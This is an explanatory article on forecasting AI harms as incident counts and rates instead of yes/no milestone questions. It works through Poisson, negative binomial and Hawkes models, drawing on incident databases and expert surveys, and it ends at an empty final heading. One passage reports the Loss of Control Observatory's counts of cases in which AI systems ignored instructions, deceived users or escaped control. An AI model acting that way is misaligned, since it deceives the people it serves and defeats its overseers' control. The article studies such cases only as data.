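# Forecasting AI incidents as rates instead of yes/no questions

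## Counts, rates and yes/no questions

People who forecast harm from artificial intelligence mostly use yes/no questions with a deadline, such as "Will an AI system cause a disaster by 2030?" They could also ask for a number, as in "How many AI incidents will this database record next quarter?" Yes/no questions suit an event that would happen at most once and that everyone would recognise. Asking for a number works better for events that keep happening, such as deepfake scams, crashes of self-driving cars, or newly discovered ways to get a chatbot past its safety rules. Everyone expects more of these, but people can usefully disagree about how many there will be and how fast the number is growing.

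A milestone question is a yes/no question about whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains a typical one. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Such an event would settle the question as soon as it happened, but if none happens, the answers can't be scored until 2051.

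A count is the number of events that a stated source records in a stated period. The drug company Roche put a count question to the public on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026) in February. It wanted to know how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, would report for the four months from February to May. The OECD publishes monthly totals in a chart, and that chart was the resolution source, meaning the publication whose figure settles the question. The same four months had brought 59 such events in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the question's first day the crowd spread its probability like this:

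| Incidents and hazards, February to May 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

This is a rough predictive distribution, a forecast that gives a probability to every possible count, with the counts grouped into five ranges. It gives a reader more information than a single best guess. The total had risen by three quarters the year before, and the range the crowd thought most likely allows for a rise of about 30% at most, so most of the probability was on slower growth. The crowd still gave about a one in five chance to a count of 135 or more. These were first guesses, probably from a handful of people, since every range had been at 20% a day earlier.

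### Incidents and the databases that list them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or, under some definitions, in a near miss. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice to talk someone into a bank transfer. This is plainly an incident if the money is sent, but if a bank clerk stops the transfer, the answer depends on the definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) accepts such a case as near harm if the sources document what happened. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. Roche asked for the total number of incidents and hazards.

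Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, takes its incident figures from two databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, is a public collection of news stories and other documents about harm involving AI. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically searches worldwide news coverage every day and uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter.

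Stanford HAI reports 233 AIID incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly count was under 100 until 2022. AIM counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, against a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average, AIM records about as many incidents in five weeks as the AIID did in all of 2025. Both counts can be sound, because the databases collect incidents differently, but "How many AI incidents will there be in 2027?" has no answer until someone specifies the database. It also helps to specify the date on which the count will be checked, because both past and current totals can change as new entries are added.

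A rate is the expected number of events per unit of time. The AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 come to about 30 a month, or one a day. People often confuse a rate with a count, which is the number of events that happened. A forecaster has to infer the rate from counts. AIM's January figure was a third above its six-month average. The underlying rate may have risen, or January may have been high by chance. The February forecast depends on which is true, and one month's count isn't enough to tell.

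### What the number is a number of

Someone who asks how many AI incidents to expect could want the recorded count, the true number of events (including those that no journalist or editor ever heard of), or the number per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use or opportunity in which an event could occur, such as the miles that a fleet of robotaxis drives or the conversations that people hold with a chatbot. "Three crashes per million miles" is a rate per unit of exposure. A simple product connects the three quantities:

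recorded count = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share of events that reach the record

A hypothetical chatbot holds 100 million conversations a month. Two in every million end in harm, which makes 200 harmful events, and an incident database records one in twenty of them, or 10 entries. Some months later, the database shows 20 entries a month. If people now use the chatbot twice as much, there are 400 harmful events a month, but the rate is still two per million conversations. If the chatbot has become twice as dangerous, there are also 400 harmful events, but the rate is four per million. If reporters now cover twice as large a share of harmful events, neither the number of events nor the rate has changed. The database shows the same 20 entries in all three cases, but each case calls for a different response.

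*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) names these same three causes of a rising count. It borrows methods from disease surveillance, where officials have long worked with late and patchy case reports, and concludes that decision-makers can't reliably tell the causes apart using uncorrected totals. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). He also said that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of their stories reach the database.

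The ratio can also move the opposite way from the count. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents seem to attract more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean that AI causes less harm for the amount of AI there is. It could as easily mean that newspapers print more AI stories of other kinds, and a share of news is a poor measure of use. Self-driving cars are a clearer example. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, described them as spreading more widely while getting safer per mile. Total crashes could go up or down, depending on which trend is faster.

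Even a complete count of incidents depends on a rule for what makes one event. Around the turn of 2026, after an update, users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and minors. One estimate in Booth puts the pace at 6,700 sexualised images an hour. This could count as one incident or many thousands. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unsolved problems whether to count repeats of the same failure once or many times, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

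Despite these problems, forecasters use the recorded count because they need an answer that somebody can look up, and nobody observes the true number of incidents. A rate per unit of use requires a trustworthy measure of use. California has the data for self-driving cars, because it records the miles that companies test on its roads and makes them report their collisions, but few other AI products have comparable records. Most count questions about AI are therefore about how many incidents a database will record, and the forecaster or the reader has to work out separately what that count implies about the true number or rate.

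### Who asks for these forecasts

Regulators need to know roughly how many incident reports to expect so they can plan staffing and budgets. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that broader reporting rules may add to the burden on the receiving authorities, particularly if staff must review reports by hand. An office that expects 40 reports a year needs a different budget from one that expects 4,000, and even a well-judged probability of catastrophe by 2050 does not help it set that budget.

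Companies want to know what to prepare for, which is presumably why Roche asked about its own industry. A survey that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey shows that companies can miss a rise in the number of incidents if they ask only whether one will happen. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but among those that did, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Business leaders were describing their own firms, so the rise may partly reflect better record-keeping.

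Insurers have a more basic need for rates, because they price a policy by starting from how often a loss occurs and how much it costs. If one policyholder in 500 makes a $200,000 claim each year, the insurer has to collect $400 a year from each policyholder just to cover the claims. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident reports, along with preventing repeats and spotting new kinds of risk. But data on the frequency and size of AI losses are missing, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. CSIS wants a federal incident database, modeled on the one for aviation safety, to supply the missing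 data. Better counts would solve only part of the problem, because insurers also can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist.

Some forecasting organisations already ask both kinds of question. In the same survey that produced the 62% and 70% figures, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. The FBI's figure for 2025 was nearly $21 billion. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The answer is in dollars rather than events, but as with a count question, a new official figure comes out every year and forecasters can learn from it.

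Sidhu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, describe the analysis of incidents as "nascent" in AI safety, while incident forecasting is established practice in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping. Cybersecurity is probably the nearest comparison, because forecasters there also predict the length of a public list. Every year the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecasts how many software flaws will enter the CVE list, the standard public catalogue. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, but a wide interval can still help a team decide how much spare capacity to keep. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* quotes FIRST's description of the forecast as "a critical planning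 tool for security teams".

By the middle of the year, the forecasters expected roughly 66,000 CVEs, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). That is above the median forecast but well inside the interval. They attributed the surge to AI-assisted discovery of flaws and to changes in reporting, both of which can raise the count even if software has not become worse. So even in a field with years of practice and a well-kept list, a forecast can get the count about right without showing whether the underlying problem has grown.

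A forecaster of AI incidents has to work out how to word a question so that people can answer it with a distribution they believe, how to score that distribution against the single number that results, and what rising totals in the AIID and AIM measure. The harder question is whether forecasts of rates would show trouble coming before the milestone questions did, or would only describe more precisely trouble that had already begun.

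## What a yes/no question loses and when it loses nothing

Readers can convert a forecast rate into the probability that an event will happen at least once by any given date. They can also convert a yes/no probability into a rate, which lets them compare forecasts made in different forms. Both conversions depend on assumptions about how events occur over time, and those assumptions are sometimes wrong for AI incidents.

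### From a rate to a probability and back

If events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

Here λ (lambda) is the rate, T is the length of the period and e is a constant, about 2.718. The expected number of events in the period is λT. The formula comes from dividing the period into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λT/n of containing an event, so the chance that all of them are empty is about (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

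The US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* applies the formula to a place that averages one sizeable earthquake a year. The chance of at least one is 22% over three months and 63% over a year, so 37% of years have none. Similarly, *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's Office of Emergency Services, gives a "100-year" event a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years.

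Going the other way, the rate is

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 10% chance over five years works out at 0.021 events a year, or about one every 47 years.

Both formulas are accurate only if one event doesn't change the chance of the next. USGS gives the example of an imaginary fault that produces exactly one earthquake every calendar year. On October 1, the formula gives a 22% chance of an earthquake before the new year, but the true chance is zero if this year's earthquake has already happened and 100% if it hasn't. AI incidents are more likely to come in bursts, because a newly published jailbreak attracts copycats. For a given average rate, bursts mean more periods with no events, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one. If the rate changes in a predictable way, the forecaster can replace λT with the expected count over the whole period.

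### How much the answer leaves out

Statisticians measure the loss with Fisher information, which describes how well an observation distinguishes between nearby values of an unknown quantity. If one kind of observation has half as much Fisher information as another, forecasters need about twice as many observations of that kind to estimate the quantity equally well.

Let μ stand for the expected count, λT. When events are independent, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Such a count carries information of 1/μ about its mean, by a short derivation that appears in *A Pessimistic Approximation for the Fisher Information Measure* (2015). For a yes/no answer, the information is the square of how fast P changes with μ, divided by the variance of the answer, P(1 − P). P changes at a rate of e^(−μ), and the expression simplifies to 1/(e^μ − 1). Dividing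 this by 1/μ gives the share of the information that survives:

share kept = μ / (e^μ − 1)

Sroka and Nagaraja (2018) derived the reciprocal of the same ratio in *Odds ratios from logistic, geometric, Poisson, and negative binomial regression models*. They were writing for medical researchers, who often reduce a count, such as the number of sugary drinks a child has, to "any or none".

| Expected count | Share kept by "at least one?" | Share kept if the date of the first event is also on record |
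|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 16% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |

A yes/no question loses almost nothing when the expected count is 0.1, because two events in the same period are so unlikely that "yes" nearly always means one. When the expected count is 5, "yes" comes up 99.3% of the time, and at 10 it would come up even more often, so the answer gives almost no information about whether the problem has doubled. The AIID recorded about 30 incidents a month in 2025. If they arrived independently, the chance of a month with none would be about one in ten trillion.

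The last column is fairer to milestone questions, because most of them close on the day the event happens, which shows how long it took. The information then depends on how many of the expected events the question counts. It counts only the first, so it keeps P/μ of the information.

In Sroka and Nagaraja's simulations with Poisson counts, confidence intervals from the full counts were 75% to 79% as wide as those from yes/no data. For the same chance of at least one event, yes/no data lose more information when the counts are overdispersed (more variable than a Poisson distribution allows).

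These figures describe what people can learn from outcomes. A forecast can contain more information than an outcome, since a forecast of 63% implies an expected count of one if the formula holds. But the same 63% could come from a forecaster who sees a 37% chance that a new safeguard ends the problem and a 63% chance of about ten incidents. That forecaster expects about six incidents on average, and the yes/no answer doesn't show the difference. Large expected counts are also hard to express as probabilities, because counts of 5 and 10 correspond to 99.3% and 99.995%, and few people could reliably choose between them.

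### Moving the threshold

"Will there be more than 30 incidents next month?" is also a yes/no question, but for the AIID it is much better than "Will there be any?" When counts are large, a Poisson distribution looks like a bell curve with a standard deviation of √μ. If the threshold is at the middle of the curve, the chance of "yes" changes by about 0.4/√μ for each extra expected event, and the variance of the answer is 1/4. The same calculation as before gives information of 2/(πμ), which is 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the full count.

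To choose a good threshold for a yes/no question, the writer has to know roughly what the count will be. A threshold one standard deviation from the middle keeps 44% of the count's information about the rate, and a threshold two standard deviations away keeps 13%. In a month with 30 expected incidents, the standard deviation is between 5 and 6, so "more than 41?" is a poor question because 41 is about two standard deviations above the expected count.

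With the best placement, two thresholds keep 81% of the information in the full distribution, three keep 88% and four keep 92%. Roche's question about healthcare incidents had four thresholds, at 75, 105, 135 and 165. If the expected count had been 120 and incidents had been independent, these would have kept only about 57%, less than one well-placed threshold. The count would have landed between 105 and 135 about five times in six, so the two outer thresholds would have added almost no information. Real incident counts vary more than that, which makes wide ranges more sensible.

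### The rate behind a 62% forecast

In the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which closed on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031.

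The median expert's probability is therefore 62% × 0.25 = 15.5% by 2031 and 62% × 0.5 = 31% by 2035. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) use the same structure to interpret prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. They write the chance of an event by a given date as the chance that it happens by the last deadline, times the chance that, if it does, it happens by the given date.

The reverse formula turns 15.5% into 0.168 expected events, or 0.030 a year over the five years and seven months from June 2026 to the end of 2031. The total rises to 0.371 by the end of 2035, so the four years from 2032 through 2035 add 0.203, or 0.051 a year. The superforecasters' figures are calculated from their 70%.

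| Period | Median expert, events per 100 years | Median superforecaster, events per 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to end of 2031 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The institute specifies the end of the year for 2050 but not for 2031 or 2035. If "by 2031" means before 2031 begins, the experts' rates become 3.7, 5.1 and 3.7. On either reading, the implied rate rises in the early 2030s and then falls. Uncertainty about the true rate could explain the fall, even if the experts expect AI to keep spreading and don't expect it to become safer after 2035. For example, someone might think the true rate is equally likely to be 10 events per 100 years or 1. Their average would start at 5.5, but ten years without an event would be evidence for the lower rate and would reduce the average to 3.6.

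The exact shape deserves little weight, partly because the calculation multiplies medians. Suppose three experts give the event a 30%, 62% and 90% chance of happening, and a 70%, 20% and 50% chance of happening by 2035 if it happens at all. The medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 21%, 12% and 45%, with a median of 21%. Multiplying the medians is exact only if the same expert gives the median answer to both questions. The panel disagrees enough for this to matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in its forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Timing is also hard to forecast. Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in Polymarket prices on geopolitical conflicts concerned when an event would happen, so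 the 62% is probably more reliable than its division into periods.

The conversion also raises the question of what happens after the first disaster, which the survey left out. A 62% chance of at least one event by the end of 2050 corresponds to 0.97 expected events and a 25% chance of two or more. These figures hold only if the first disaster leaves the rate unchanged. It might lower the rate by leading governments to impose strict rules, or raise it by showing attackers what is possible. The panel most often expected such events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, both of which could happen again.

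### The case for yes/no questions

A yes/no question loses nothing when an event can happen only once, such as the first time a government blocks an AI release. It loses very little when events are rare. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. At that rate, asking whether at least one will occur in ten years keeps more than 98% of the information in the count. But the experts gave a yearly risk, so even a forecast of a rare event doesn't need a deadline. Their estimate rose to 1.5% a year if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the risk would then be 14% instead of 3%.

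The answer to a question about a one-time event also depends heavily on the question's wording. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The models were already public, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order didn't count. A question about the number of government restrictions on AI models could have included it.

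People understand a yes/no question but can easily misread the answer, because a single probability mixes whether something will happen with when. Fan and colleagues give the example of the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, Polymarket traders put the chance of a strike by February 28 at 20%, by March 31 at 63% and by December 31 at 75%. The 20% mostly reflected doubt about the date, not about whether there would be a strike. As rates, these probabilities are about 3% a day for the rest of February, 2.5% a day in March and 0.14% a day after that, which means traders expected a strike soon or probably not at all that year.

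Someone who saw only the December price and assumed a steady rate would have put the chance of a strike by February 28 at about 3%. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which looks for signs of insider trading on prediction markets, uses a steady rate but calls it "a deliberately weak baseline". *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) found that a single rate was a poor fit for markets on regulatory decisions, and suggested separating announcements from formal decisions. Seeing that a rate changes over time requires probabilities for several deadlines.

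A fixed deadline causes another misreading. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) explains that the price of a deadline question drifts towards zero as time passes without the event. At a constant rate, the experts' 62% would fall to 44% by the middle of 2036 and 17% by the middle of 2046, only because less time would remain. A newspaper that followed the number would report falling risk even though the yearly risk had stayed the same. Asking about "the next 12 months" every year avoids this and is close to asking for a rate.

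The best argument for a yes/no question is that it can match a decision. If an office has enough staff for 150 incident reports a quarter, its manager needs to know whether there will be more than 150 before hiring another reviewer, and a yes/no question loses nothing for that decision. A predictive distribution would give the same answer, and it would also help the manager decide how many reviewers to hire or whether to hire if the office's capacity changed to 200.

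Many limits on acceptable risk are annual, so a reader has to convert a probability that covers several years before comparing it with them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and thought 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. MIT Sloan describes the risks as far above standard limits of tolerability. Over five years, 10% comes to about 2.1% a year.

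### Checking answers across time horizons

Rates make it easier to spot forecasts that contradict each other. The clearest case is a lower probability for a later deadline, which would imply a negative rate. This is impossible because an event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Fan and colleagues found that markets priced a later deadline more than two cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days they examined for each set of deadlines. Traders tend to remove such mistakes because they can profit from them, but nothing similar corrects survey answers.

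Other problems are visible only after conversion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. On September 10, 2026, they put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%. Each list rises steadily, as it should. The implied rates look stranger:

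| Period | AI-caused, events per 10,000 years | Any cause, events per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 1 | 4 |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 14 | 32 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 29 | 39 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 14 | 24 |

The AI-caused rate jumps fourteenfold after the first year. Rapid AI progress could explain some of that, but the rate for other disasters also jumps. Subtracting the AI-caused rate from the total leaves 3 events per 10,000 years in the first year, 18 in the next period and about 10 in each later one. It is hard to see why pandemics, nuclear wars and other non-AI disasters should become six times as likely after September 2027. Part of the reason may be that a disaster takes time to kill so many people, so one that starts next summer might miss the 12-month deadline. The subtraction is also approximate because it uses medians. But the models may just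 have given a figure that was too low for the first year or too high for 2030. The human experts' answers to a similar question about AI-caused catastrophe (0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100) imply much steadier rates of 7, 9 and 6 events per 10,000 years.

These checks don't require waiting until 2100. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models' probabilities for stock returns were consistent with one another, including returns several years in the future. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and people whose probabilities contradict each other can end up accepting one. A forecaster can pass these checks and still be wrong, for example by giving the same mistaken rate for every period.

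Rates also help to compare forecasts for different kinds of harm, because the rates of independent causes add up. USGS, for example, adds the earthquake rates of all the sources near a site. If the 18 AI risks in the study of 272 experts were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. That study defines a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance, by the end of 2031, of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Much of the gap could come from the other study's inclusion of democracy and privacy, and from overlap between its 18 risks, since one cyberattack might belong under several of them. With complete overlap, the 85% would shrink to 10%, so the two surveys don't strictly contradict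 each other. Anyone who cites both should still say how much overlap they assume.

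## Probability models for incident counts

If incidents happen independently at a known, steady rate and the expected count is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly n incidents as

P(n) = e^(−μ) × μ^n / n!

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A forecaster who expects three incidents a month should give a 5% chance to a month with none, 22% to exactly three and 8% to six or more.

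The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, μ. Suppose a month is divided into tiny slices, each with a small, independent chance p of containing an incident. The count in each slice has mean p and variance p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p. Means and variances both add across independent slices, so the variance for the whole month also equals the mean. The standard deviation is therefore √μ, which makes the forecast very narrow relative to the mean when μ is large.

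A Poisson model can give too narrow a range for AI incident counts. If a forecaster had used the AIID's 2024 total of 233 as the expected count for 2025, the model's standard deviation would have been about 15. The actual count was 362, more than eight standard deviations higher. Under that model, the chance of a count that high was about three in a quadrillion.

The obvious mistake is to ignore growth. The 2024 total was 56% above the 149 incidents that *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives for 2023, and another 56% rise would have meant 364 incidents in 2025, almost exactly the actual total. But nobody could know that the growth would repeat. A 30% rise would have meant 303 incidents, and an 80% rise would have meant 419. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 364 nearly excludes both totals, since it puts 95% of its probability between about 327 and 401. This range is too narrow because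 the forecast allows for chance variation around a known rate but not for uncertainty about the rate itself.

### Why incidents come in bursts

AI incidents often share a cause, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. A new product can set off many at once. Abraham and colleagues found 0.7 deepfake incidents a month in the AIID from October 2021 to December 2022, and 6.7 a month over the next 25 months. They say Roop, a free face-swapping program, triggered the surge of 2023. Media attention may also affect the counts. In their data, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, although chance could explain this.

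The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long Term Resilience runs in Britain, recorded an even sharper burst. It collects cases in which AI systems ignored instructions, deceived users or escaped their control. The count rose from 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If the expected count was 158, July's count was almost 12 Poisson standard deviations above it. Eastern Eye reports that the project relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers who use AI at work. A new coding tool could therefore produce many cases in the same month, and so could one popular post that prompts other developers to share their own stories.

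Editors can also produce bursts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new AIID entries for August to October 2025. The February 2026 roundup lists 108, the entry numbers imply 109 for the next quarter, and the August 2026 roundup lists 148. The first three quarters averaged 106, so the last was four Poisson standard deviations above that average. Part of the reason is that Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and several describe events from 2025.

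The choice of what to count also affects the spread. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean when they grouped incident data by the date of the news reports. One crash can generate dozens of reports, and the 75 self-driving incidents in their data had 565 in total. When they grouped the self-driving incidents by the date they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean. These incidents averaged 0.62 a month. A Poisson distribution with that mean predicts no incidents in 54% of months, and the actual share was 57%. A Poisson distribution can therefore describe a short list of rare incidents quite well, even if it fits the news coverage of the same incidents badly.

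### Adding uncertainty about the rate

Forecasters can widen a Poisson forecast by giving the rate a distribution of its own. Suppose that, at the start of 2025, a forecaster allows for slightly slower growth than in 2024 and expects 340 incidents for the year, but wouldn't be surprised by 250 or 450. A gamma distribution can represent this belief. It covers only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the high side. Its two parameters are the mean, μ, and a shape, k, which is larger when the forecaster is more certain. The standard deviation is μ/√k, so with k = 20 it is 22% of the mean, or 76 incidents.

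To forecast the count, imagine picking a rate at random from the gamma distribution and then a Poisson count at that rate. The count now varies for two reasons. Chance contributes a variance of μ on average, and uncertainty about the rate contributes μ²/k. Together they give

variance = μ + μ²/k

With μ = 340 and k = 20, the negative binomial variance, μ + μ²/k, is 340 + 5,780 = 6,120. The standard deviation is 78, compared with 18 for a Poisson forecast with the same mean. The 90% interval is roughly 220 to 480, compared with 310 to 370 for the Poisson.

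Counts built in this way follow a negative binomial distribution. The chance of exactly n incidents is

P(n) = Γ(n + k) / (n! × Γ(k)) × (k / (k + μ))^k × (μ / (k + μ))^n

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As k grows, the forecaster becomes surer of the rate and the distribution approaches a Poisson.

| Expected count | Poisson standard deviation | Negative binomial standard deviation, k = 20 |
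|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 340 | 18 | 78 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 449 |

Uncertainty about the rate adds almost nothing to the spread of counts when the expected count is one, but it accounts for nearly all of the spread when the expected count is 340. The self-driving data therefore include too few incidents to show whether the rate was steady. Their mean of 0.62 and variance of 0.75 fit a k of about 3, which would mean a rate uncertain by 58% either way.

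The easiest way to choose k is from the errors of past forecasts. If the expected count has typically been wrong by 10%, k should be about 100, and if by 30%, about 11. This works well for large counts because chance adds little to the error. Researchers can also estimate k from the counts themselves. A k of 2 best fitted Abraham and colleagues' monthly deepfake data, but it was the largest value tried, so the true spread may be smaller. At the 13.2 incidents a month they found for February to September 2025, a k of 2 gives a standard deviation of 10, while a Poisson distribution gives 3.6.

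A monthly k can't be reused for a whole year without checking how the months are related. If the rate varies independently each month, high and low months partly cancel out. With an expected 340 incidents a year and a k of 20 for each month separately, the yearly standard deviation is 29. It is 78 if the same k describes uncertainty about a single rate that applies to all 12 months. Uncertainty about growth is mostly shared across months, because a forecaster who has underestimated growth will be too low in nearly every month.

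The extra spread also lowers the chance of at least one incident. With an expected count of one, that chance is 63% for a Poisson forecast and 50% for a negative binomial forecast with k = 1.

### Updating the rate

A gamma distribution is easy to revise when a new count arrives. The shape k acts like a number of incidents already seen, and k divided by the expected rate acts like the time spent watching. The forecaster who expects 340 incidents a year expects 28.3 a month. With k = 20, that belief is worth as much as having seen 20 incidents in 0.71 months. If the next month brings n incidents, the new expected rate is

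(20 + n) / (0.71 + 1)

If 40 incidents occur in January, the expected rate rises from 28 to about 35 a month. The forecast for the whole year is the 40 counted plus 11 months at the new rate, or about 427. Its standard deviation falls from 78 to 54. If 20 incidents occur in January, the expected rate falls to about 23 a month and the forecast for the year falls to 278.

The January count gets 59% of the weight in this calculation because the earlier belief carried less information than a month of data. This weighting is reasonable only if the January count follows a Poisson distribution for a given rate. If 15 of the 40 entries came from one editor's search through old newspapers, the update would be far too strong.

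The forecaster can roughly correct for overdispersion by dividing the new evidence by the ratio of its variance to its mean. That ratio is about four for the AIID's last four quarterly additions, so January would count as 10 incidents in a quarter of a month, which raises the expected rate to 31 instead of 35. Four quarters are too few to measure overdispersion well, but ignoring it would be worse. If the rate drifts over time, the forecaster can also shrink both stored numbers by a few per cent each month, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. The latest month needs further care because late reports will still add to its count.

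### When one incident leads to another

Hawkes processes, named after the statistician who defined them in 1971, model copycat incidents by letting each event temporarily raise the rate of further events:

rate at time t = background rate + the sum of g(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events

Here tᵢ is the time of an earlier event, and the function g describes how much that event adds to the rate and how quickly the effect fades. In an example from *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), the background rate is half an event per unit of time. Each event adds 1 to the rate, and this increase fades as e^(−2t), so over time each event directly causes 1/2 of another event on average. Those events cause another 1/4, and so on. Counting the original event, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the long-run rate is twice the background rate.

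The choice between a Hawkes process and the gamma update matters most just after a surge, when people are most likely to want a forecast. In the gamma update, a high month raises the estimate of a constant underlying rate, so the forecast for later months stays high. In a Hawkes process, the rate jumps and then falls back towards its background level. For the Loss of Control Observatory, the gamma update would forecast that August will also be well above June's level, while a Hawkes process could forecast a return to about 160 cases within weeks.

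Monthly totals aren't enough to determine which model is right. In the example above, the variance of counts over long periods is four times their mean, about the same ratio as in the AIID's recent quarters. But Atherton's search through Kosovo's newspapers adds to the AIID's ratio without any incident causing another. The dates of individual events would help, because imitators should appear soon after the original. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) warns that grouping events into long periods can hide this pattern. Models for grouped data do exist, and *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) describes one for incidents in a forensic hospital.

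A shared cause can also make incidents look as if they triggered one another. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) fits a Hawkes model to a public list of cyberattacks. When the model included newly published software flaws, the estimate of how much attacks triggered one another could fall by half. A model of AI incidents that left out product launches would probably overestimate imitation in the same way, by attributing the effect of a new tool to copycats. Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes processes for the AIID but decided the data were too sparse to fit them reliably.

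### The hackathon forecast

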